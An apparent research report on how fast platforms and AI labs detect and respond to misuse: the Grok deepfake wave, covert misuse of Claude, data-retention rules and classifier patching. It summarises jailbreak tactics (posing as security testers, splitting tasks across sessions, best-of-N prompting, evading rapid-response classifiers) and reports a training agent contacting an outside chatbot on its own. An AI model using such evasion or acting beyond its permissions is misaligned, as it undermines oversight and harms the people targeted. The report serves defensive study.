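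Oh's hourly figure is probably too low. If 6,700 images were 85 percent of Grok's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, whereas the Times' total averages about 20,400 an hour over nine days. CCDH's estimate is also higher than Oh's, averaging about 11,400 sexualised images an hour. It seems likely that Oh's collection caught only part of what Grok posted. January 5 could instead have been an unusually quiet day, but that seems less likely because X's head of product boasted on January 6 that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

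### What a day of delay meant

On the day Oh analysed, Grok made 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If that rate held on the other days, each day of delay added 160,800 images, and a complete stop on January 2 instead of January 9 would have prevented about 1.1 million.

The longer counts offer a rough check on the assumption. Nine days at Oh's rate gives about 1.4 million images, while the Times' count is 1.8 million for women alone. The calculation therefore probably underestimates how many images each day of delay added at the peak.

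It overstates the harm done per day in late December, when the wave was still small. Grok posted about 35,000 images of all kinds a day in the nine days before December 31 and about 490,000 a day in the next nine, so about 93 percent of the images from those 18 days came on or after December 31. Turning the feature off on December 30 would have prevented few images that day, but very likely most of the wave.

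### Detection or decision?

Detection should have been easy, because Grok published the images on a platform that xAI owned. AI Forensics' sample suggests that about 53% of Grok's pictures from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire, so checking 100 of them would have revealed the pattern. X knew by January 2 at the latest, when India's IT ministry gave it 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene content.

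If the wave began on December 28, detection took at most five days, and the block came twelve days later, on January 14. If Musk's bikini post of December 31 counts as detection, those figures become three and fourteen days, though the post shows only that he knew about bikini edits, not that he knew people were making them of women who had not agreed. Either way, at least 70 percent of the response latency on X came after the company knew.

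Some of those days may have gone into engineering, since a filter has to recognise a real person, judge the clothing and still allow harmless edits. X has not said when it began work on one. But X could have taken the cruder step of switching off the feature, which it had introduced only days earlier. Harrison Dupré argues that a normal company would have disconnected the chatbot from the platform until it had solved the problem. The twelve days therefore look mostly like a decision to keep the feature running. Record engagement gave X a commercial reason to do so, but this doesn't prove that it was the motive.

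xAI's account puts the responsibility on users. X said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity, that it removed illegal material and suspended the accounts behind it, and that it worked with the police. Charging for image editing fits this approach, since a subscriber with a credit card on file is in theory easier to identify. Musk wrote on January 14 that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and he invited people to try to break its image moderation. CCDH's count doesn't directly contradict him, because it includes children in swimwear. However, a nonprofit in Paris reviewed 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app, and judged that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity.

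Many victims told Nolan that X left their reports unanswered and the images online. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, found sexualised pictures of herself, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14. She said that many of the accounts targeting her were already paying subscribers, so the January 9 restriction would not have stopped them. After she complained publicly, X removed her verified status. When she sued xAI on January 15, the company countersued her for breaking its terms of service.

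Takedowns also lagged behind the fix. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, its image could remain accessible through a direct link.

The company had also done little to prepare. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The team's size could explain why a good filter took weeks to build, but turning the feature off would have required only one person with authority.

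### What regulators contributed

Several governments acted before X did. French prosecutors promised an investigation on January 2. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to provide an explanation, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok on January 8. X introduced the paywall on January 9, the day of Ofcom's deadline. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so on January 11. X announced the broader restriction on January 14.

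The timing suggests that this pressure sped up the decision, but victims, journalists and US senators were also pressing X at the same time. The better evidence comes from the Philippines, which blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the block five days later, after xAI committed to removing specific tools. The threat of losing a whole country's users seems to have worked within days. In the United States, where xAI is based, Grok was still running with limited government intervention on January 19, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

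Regulators could do less about the standalone service. Ofcom said in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers material users share with each other, but generally not pictures a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's own site. X's January measures had a similar gap, although nothing in the public record shows that xAI intended it.

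### The Taylor Swift images of January 2024

The best-known post of fake Taylor Swift nudes gained an average of about 2.6 million views an hour in the 17 hours before X removed it. The Swift images spread widely because a few posts drew very large audiences, so deleting a single post quickly could have prevented much of the harm. Deleting single posts would not have worked against Grok, because at Oh's rate it would have made about 114,000 new images in 17 hours, mostly of people with no fan base to report them.

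The response to the Grok images took about twice as long as Microsoft's response to the Swift images, though it should have been faster. Microsoft had changed its image generator by the following week, after journalists traced the Swift images to it. Nobody had to trace the Grok images because each one appeared under Grok's name, and one company owned both the generator and the platform.

### The position in December 2026

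Grok continued to produce and host such images after January. In June, Wired reporters found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. xAI had limited image generation on its site and app to paying subscribers in March. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

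Canada reached a finding first. On June 11, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that X and xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards and violated federal privacy law. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes a remark that "these measures should've been put in place at the outset, not after the fact." xAI accepted only some of the commissioner's recommendations.

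The larger regulators have been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open in October, had been narrowed to illegal content, and had not yet reached a provisional finding. The European Commission opened a case on January 26 and had not decided it by December 3, a day after an EU ban on nudification apps began to apply. Ofcom must let a company respond to provisional findings before it decides, and it argues that a fair process makes its decisions more likely to hold up. This process is far too slow to stop a wave of images that peaks within two weeks, though a fine might make the next company decide faster.

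Courts have not ruled on the main claims. xAI faces suits from women and teenagers whose photos users altered, from the city of Baltimore and from a British member of parliament. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. It tried to block a Minnesota law against providing nudification tools, but a judge refused a preliminary injunction in September, according to Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. In its filing for a stock market listing, Musk's company SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

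## How long does covert misuse go unnoticed?

Anyone could see and count the Grok images on X, but hackers, fraudsters and propagandists hide how they use a model, and usually only the company that runs it has the logs. The few published durations range from days to several months. They don't establish a typical detection time, because labs publish only the cases they caught and seldom say when the misuse began.

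### Why covert misuse is hard to see

An intruder and a security tester may ask a model the same questions. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question could come from the company's own staff.

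Some users divide their work to take advantage of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes a group in Yemen that was developing rocket guidance software. The group spread the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose. In a fraud case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. Most of the victims thought they were talking to humans, so they had little reason to complain.

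Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software access a model at that customer's expense. The lab then sees a paying customer with a somewhat unusual workload.

Labs have one advantage over social networks because they may see a campaign while someone is still planning it. Operators can also be candid with a chatbot. A man in Bangladesh who used Claude to mass-produce false stories wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A covert influence network described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had ChatGPT polish its internal work reports.

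### From the first flag to the victim

Detection may begin with a safety classifier that flags a single request. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators then found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

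A slower method is to look for patterns across many stored conversations from different days and accounts. It can catch misuse that checks of single requests miss, but only after enough of the pattern has built up. Most of what it finds may be harmless. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

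Outside tips revealed two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's collection. The research project All Eyes on Wagner reported a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned of a Kenyan campaign that had returned to OpenAI's platform. Outside information can also link an account to a crime. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had publicly described. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address reportedly used for phishing.

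Human investigators then have to judge whether the activity is misuse and find the other accounts involved. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so banning the first one would have achieved little. Investigators may also need help from other labs, because an operation may use different models for different steps (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026).

Banning accounts does not always end the misuse. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. Measuring response latency only up to the ban would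 understate it in all three cases.

Finally, the lab tells victims, authorities and other companies. In a hacking case this may help more than the ban, because the victim can then change stolen passwords and close any backdoors.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

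The hackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software gave Claude one small technical task at a time, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a person stepped in perhaps four to six times in each intrusion campaign, for example to approve a break-in or choose which data to take.

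The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. By then the hackers had stolen credentials, created backdoor accounts and copied private data, which Claude had sorted by intelligence value. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had also handed lasting access to other teams. A ban could stop them from using Claude, but they could still use a backdoor until the victim closed it. Claude's errors hindered them somewhat, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

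Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations where it judged this appropriate. It announced the case on November 13, about two months after detection.

Ten days is a long time compared with the speed of the attacks. In one example, Claude took 1 to 4 hours to find a weakness and break into a system, and a person reviewed the work for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort a database, and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. Together, these steps took 3 to 10 hours of Claude's time, not counting the time spent collecting passwords in between. For a victim whose network the hackers had already entered, how soon Anthropic banned the account involved mattered much more than when it finished the investigation.

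Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so even in this case the detection time is unknown. Claude tracked the work across sessions spanning several days, so the campaign probably lasted at least that long, but it could have been running for months.

### What the published cases disclose

The table lists the more informative durations from Anthropic's two reports.

| Case | What Anthropic disclosed | What is missing |
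|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Ten days of investigation after detection | When the campaign began |
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | They used one stolen API key for about three weeks | When Anthropic or the key's owner noticed |
| Hacktivist targeting European political parties | A month-long campaign, run entirely on stolen keys | Dates of detection and ban |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Most fake accounts created in June and July 2025; signs of coordination on September 11 | Date of the ban |
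| Russian developers of an attack drone swarm | Work started in mid-May 2026 | Dates of detection and ban |
| Researcher adapting bird flu to mammals | Several weeks of use and thousands of messages before discovery or ban | When the use began |
| Chikungunya platform | Flagged and banned within May 2026; back within days | How long it had operated before the flag |

Anthropic dates all the disruptions in its 2026 collection to between December 2025 and August 2026, which narrows some of the gaps. If that holds for each case, the network of fake news sites ran for at least four months, and the ban came at least eleven weeks after September 11. It is unclear from the wording whether Anthropic noticed the coordination that day or found it later in old articles. Anthropic still describes the ban as an early disruption because the network's 8,913 articles had attracted few real readers. If the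 date range also holds for the drone developers, they had at most three and a half months.

Some campaigns have a date after which a ban can't help. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's ban would have come at least two months after the vote.

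Three weeks is also a long time for data thieves. In one breach, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft in hours. An attacker used the stolen key to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue attacking an earlier victim.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible damage.

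Most of the users were preparing attacks, and about two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network), but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. The espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk users had more.

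The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also found more users seeking help with work inside networks they had already entered, which suggests at least some of the rise is real. This matters for response latency because a user exploring a victim's network has already done harm, while one still writing malware may not have harmed anyone yet.

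The findings cover what people did with Claude, but not the time from first misuse to ban. Anthropic could probably calculate it for many of these accounts, since it has records of their activity and the ban dates. The result might still not be representative. An account that Anthropic banned after one request would rarely leave enough detail to classify, so the sample probably favours accounts that stayed active longer.

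### Data retention

A lab can compare conversations from different weeks only if someone has kept them. Many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the requirement overrode existing agreements, even for customers who used the models through another company's cloud.

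Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the rule with an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. The attack is easy to recognise from hundreds of attempts in a row, even though each failed attempt may look like a clumsy question. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log records each access.

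Customers objected anyway. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on June 10 that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and an investigation might expose Microsoft's data to a rival. Banks and hospitals must also follow rules about who may see certain records. Anthropic had expected the requirement to be unpopular. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

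On August 19, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers keep the conversations on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI receives only the type of activity found and how serious it seems. OpenAI can act on that signal, but its staff can't read the conversation to check it. A customer who thinks the signal is wrong can choose to share more.

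About two weeks later, Anthropic changed course after pushback from businesses, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's new design, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and sends any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default as of November 2026, and the new system was due to roll out in phases. Eligible customers could meanwhile use Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. Classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored conversations from them to compare.

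Sending flags to the customer should work well against stolen keys, because the customer is a victim with good reason to act and may recognise at once that none of its employees would be scanning a foreign ministry's network at night. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model or resells access without vetting buyers. The chikungunya platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after the May bans its users still reached Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic has not said how quickly a customer must respond to a flag.

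No public evidence yet shows that the 30-day rule shortened detection. Apart from one case of copying the model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 collection involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may have driven misusers to older models, as happened with the bird flu researcher, or some misuse may have gone undetected. The rule also limits what Anthropic can learn about detection times. If an operation has been running for three months and nothing in the first two was flagged, Anthropic no longer has the records of how it started.

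### Why the caught cases can mislead

Published cases could make detection look much faster than it is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 covert operations start on the same day, and a year later the lab has caught 60 of them, the 30th on day 14 and the 50th on day 120. The median detection time is about two weeks among the caught operations but about four months among all 100, because catching half of them took that long. If the lab had caught only 40, with the 20th on day 14, the published median would still be two weeks, but the true median would be more than a year.

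The choice of which cases to publish may cause an error in the opposite direction. Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Skilled groups probably take longer to catch than a beginner who openly asks for ransomware, because an automated system may stop the beginner at the first request. The published durations could therefore overstate how long ordinary misuse goes unnoticed and understate it for the most careful operators, who may never appear in any report.

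Labs could reduce the second problem by publishing the dates of the first known violation and the ban for every account they ban, including unremarkable cases. Estimating how much they miss is harder, but they could try using outside tips. If independent researchers found 20 operations and the lab had already banned 5 of them, the lab would seem to be catching about a quarter. That estimate would be too high if the operations outsiders can spot are also easier for the lab to spot, which seems likely. Anthropic's collection includes two operations that the company learned of from outsiders, but no count of tips about accounts it had already banned.

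## How quickly can a deployed model be patched?

Once a company knows about misuse, it can ban an account or switch off a feature almost immediately, but a lasting fix takes longer. Anthropic can build a new safety classifier in under an hour, yet it says an ordinary fix takes 1 to 10 days and fixing a deep flaw takes weeks to months. Most of that time therefore seems to go into deciding what to block, checking for side effects and deploying the result.

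### The available measures

Few companies publish response times. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives time ranges for classifier fixes, as part of its case that the company's safeguards are strong enough for a model that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai described their ability to roll back models. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its classifier. The table lists measures roughly from fastest to slowest.

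| Measure | Stated time | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | None published | None, unless the company bans the wrong people |
| Switch off a feature | "Rapidly" (OpenAI) | Everyone loses the feature |
| Route requests to a weaker model | None published, but immediate for each request once a classifier is running | Worse answers for people who work in the blocked field |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Within 12 hours (Z.ai), "rapidly" (OpenAI) | Everyone loses the newer version's improvements |
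| Update a safety classifier | 16 to 24 hours (Sangfor), often 1 to 10 days (Anthropic) | Usually some extra false positives |
| Build a new kind of defence | Weeks to months (Anthropic) | Crude restrictions may have to stay in place meanwhile |
| Retrain the model | None published | The model's behaviour may change in unrelated ways |

Bans are the most precise measure, because a correct ban affects no other users. They work poorly against a jailbreak that anyone can copy. A banned user may also return, as users of the chikungunya platform did within days.

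Switching off a feature stops everyone who misuses it, including people the company has not identified. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could restrict functions such as tool use or throttle a model's capabilities. Switching off a feature would have suited the Grok case, where nearly all the harm came from one new feature. It is less useful when a chatbot answers dangerous questions, because the misused feature is the conversation itself, and the company would have to withdraw the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

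Routing is a gentler measure because the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That model could give less help to someone building a weapon. But routing can't stop a jailbreak that gets past the classifier, because the classifier decides which requests to route.

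A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version for all users. OpenAI did this after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering, which was a model fault rather than misuse. In the survey, OpenAI didn't say how many hours a rollback takes. Z.ai said it could complete a global rollback within 12 hours and had tested one in the previous year. A rollback works well if the update caused the problem. If the same jailbreak also works on the older version, the only benefit is that misusers get a less capable model.

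Retraining the main model is the slowest option. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining a frontier model is so expensive and slow that its safety training often lags the newest attacks by months or more. A separate classifier is much smaller, so a lab can update it far more often without changing the main model. Most research on fast patching is therefore about classifiers.

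### OpenAI's 35-second halt

The shortest published time is 35 seconds, but it applies to OpenAI's internal research jobs, not to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks these jobs and can stop a model's output within that time of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps. Monitoring software sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the system checks the job's permission and refuses the request if it no longer has it. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests until service returns.

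According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has takedown and emergency capabilities, but does not say how quickly they work. Stopping a public model is also a harder decision than pausing a research job, because it could interrupt service for millions of customers rather than inconvenience a few staff.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, shutting down the job. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI sent questions to an outside chatbot. The model did this on its own, without a person misusing it, but the company's response went through the same stages. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier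 AI risk*. The published account does not break down those hours. If most of them were spent working out what had happened, a 35-second switch would hardly have shortened the response.

### Training a guard on a few examples

Peng and colleagues proposed a way to update a classifier after seeing very few jailbreaks. It has four steps:

1. The lab observes one or more successful examples of a new jailbreak.
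2. A language model summarises the strategy behind each example and writes many similar attempts, aimed at different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The lab trains its guard, the classifier that checks prompts, on the examples, the variants and a set of harmless requests.
4. The lab chooses how suspicious a prompt must look before the guard blocks it, then puts the new version into service.

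Without the second step, the guard might learn to recognise only the exact text of the example. The variants help it learn what the attempts have in common.

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six known jailbreak strategies. They ran each strategy against sets of 100 harmful requests from a public collection, using separate requests for training and testing. They also altered each strategy and kept the altered version out of the defences' training data, to imitate people who modify a jailbreak after a patch. They tested GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each guarded by Meta's Llama Guard 2. Another language model produced 1,000 variants for each strategy.

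They compared five ways of using the examples and variants:

| Method | How it blocks a jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Further training of the guard | Largest reduction on both seen strategies and unseen variants |
| Regex | Text patterns that a language model writes and refines | More than a 15-fold reduction on seen strategies, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Embedding | A simple classifier that works on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on unseen variants |
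| Guard few-shot | The guard sees the five most similar known attacks next to each new prompt | Lost less on unseen variants than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | A protective text added to each prompt | Sometimes did better on unseen variants than on seen strategies |

With a single example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the seen strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Most of the gain came from proliferation. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the original examples, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time on average across both test sets, compared with about 1.3 percent with 1,000 variants per strategy. Using a better language model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned guard, though less consistently.

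All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Guard fine-tuning had the smallest effect, and Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. Two features of the test favoured guard fine-tuning. The researchers set the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and they trained it on harmless requests from the same collection of ordinary chatbot conversations that they used to measure refusals. They suspect that Llama Guard 2 had not been trained on this collection, so part of the benefit may have come from adapting to it. Ordinary conversations also include few harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as those a virologist might ask, and a guard is most likely to make mistakes on such questions.

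The unseen variants are also a fairly easy test, because Peng and colleagues prepared them in advance, while a real attacker could keep trying against the updated guard until something worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how a lab's rapid response works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

### Anthropic's test of May 2025

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a system, with its developer's permission, to find weaknesses. The prompts came from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced the kind of classifier Anthropic now uses. A language model writes the classifier's training data from a "constitution", written rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. Anthropic can therefore update a classifier by changing the rules and generating new data.

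Anthropic split the prompts into an earlier and a later half by their timestamps. It generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, so the lab could have a tested classifier in less than three hours. Anthropic adds that deployment may cause further delays, sometimes of days.

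The patch also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On a set of biology questions from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, the share of harmless questions blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thinks it could probably reduce the problem by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data, but it does not report having tested this.

Splitting by date makes the test more realistic than a random split, which would have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. But the later prompts came from the same red-teaming project, so many were probably refinements of earlier ones. The testers were also attacking the old classifier, so the results don't show how quickly they could have got past the new one.

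A success rate of 0.53 percent still means that roughly 42 prompts succeeded in the half containing about 8,000 prompts. These do little damage if they are narrow jailbreaks that each extract one vague answer, but if one of them is universal, people can copy it and the misuse continues.

### Where the extra days go

Anthropic says that it can often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting a classifier. Building and evaluating the classifier takes at most 2 hours and 40 minutes of that, and Anthropic doesn't itemise the rest. It says the schedule depends on whether the jailbreak is publicly known, how universal it is and how well it preserves the model's abilities, what resources each possible fix needs, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. Anthropic would presumably rush to fix a universal jailbreak posted on a public forum, even if the fix affected some harmless requests,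 but a narrow one known only to its finder could wait for a more careful patch.

Some of the time probably goes into repeated attempts. If the first version blocks too many harmless biology requests, engineers have to add better data, then retrain and re-evaluate. Even three rounds would take no more than eight hours at Anthropic's stated speeds, so repeated attempts can explain a delay of one day but not of ten days.

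A lab also has to check that the new classifier still stops the old attacks. Before the May 2025 release, Anthropic tested the new system on earlier attacks that had drawn detailed answers from the model. It blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for the previous system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes another check called shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores real users' requests without blocking any, so the lab can count how many it would have refused. This is a sensible precaution for a service with many users, but the jailbreak still works while the check runs.

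Ming and colleagues describe the process at one company, Sangfor, in more detail. Security staff discovered an attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new data, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. Responding to each new threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, close to Anthropic's range, and the team could handle only three or four a month.

Since April 2026, Sangfor has automated most of these steps. A person first confirms that a problem is real and describes it with at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and discard faulty ones. They also check whether the current classifier blocks too much or too little. If it blocks too many harmless requests about a new topic, for example, the next training set contains more of the cases it got wrong. A new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours and takes about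 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person having to take over.

Sangfor's results suggest that a lab could cut the time for many ordinary fixes to about a day, but Anthropic may not be able to match this. Sangfor's classifier is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the threats it covered included help with gambling as well as new jailbreak techniques. A faulty update to a classifier for biological weapons could do more damage, so more checking is reasonable.

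### Deep flaws

More training examples can't fix every weakness. Anthropic's second range, weeks to months, applies to sophisticated attacks that reveal a fundamental vulnerability requiring a new technique or a different architecture to fix.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such a redesign. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers, and further testing revealed two classes of attack that it handled badly. The replacement reads each part of an answer together with the prompt that led to it. In red-teaming, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, with roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer.

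The first version of the new design needed about 50 percent more computing power than the old one, which would have made it expensive to run on every conversation. The team therefore added a lighter first check that reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final system, this check uses signals from inside the model as it writes an answer, which takes very little extra computing power. The final version used 40 times less computing power than the first version of the new design. It would have refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, whereas the system that Sharma and colleagues tested refused 0.38 percent. On a service with 10 million requests a day, those rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 refusals a day, respectively.

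The slow fix, a redesign, reduced both vulnerabilities and refusals, while the quick patch of May 2025 improved security but made the service worse for biology users. Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 and Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, but those dates don't show how long the redesign took. A redesigned system still needs patches. Expert testers found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

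### Catching new kinds of attack

A patch may also become less effective as people invent new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own predictions as labels so that no person had to read the new prompts. With false positives held at 0.1 percent, retraining cut the average miss rate from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, which was as good as retraining with correct human labels. Monthly retraining worked equally well in the final month of the data. But if the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data, its own labels were less reliable and the results were clearly worse.

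The results suggest that routine updates can keep up with gradual change, but the data make the task look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues built 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by combining just 76 prompts from a public website with different harmful questions. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. And a ten-month average can look excellent even if the detector fails badly in the first days after a new jailbreak appears, when response latency matters most.

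In a harder test, Piet and colleagues used two automated attack methods that were absent from the training data. The retrained detector caught only 10 percent of the successful attacks from one method and 14 percent from the other. Anthropic, however, expects repeated patching to make its system more robust over time, because it has found that training against one category of jailbreak can also stop entirely new ones. The two findings are compatible if training generalises less well to attacks that differ more from the training data. The detector had learned from prompts that people wrote by hand, and the automated attacks looked very different.

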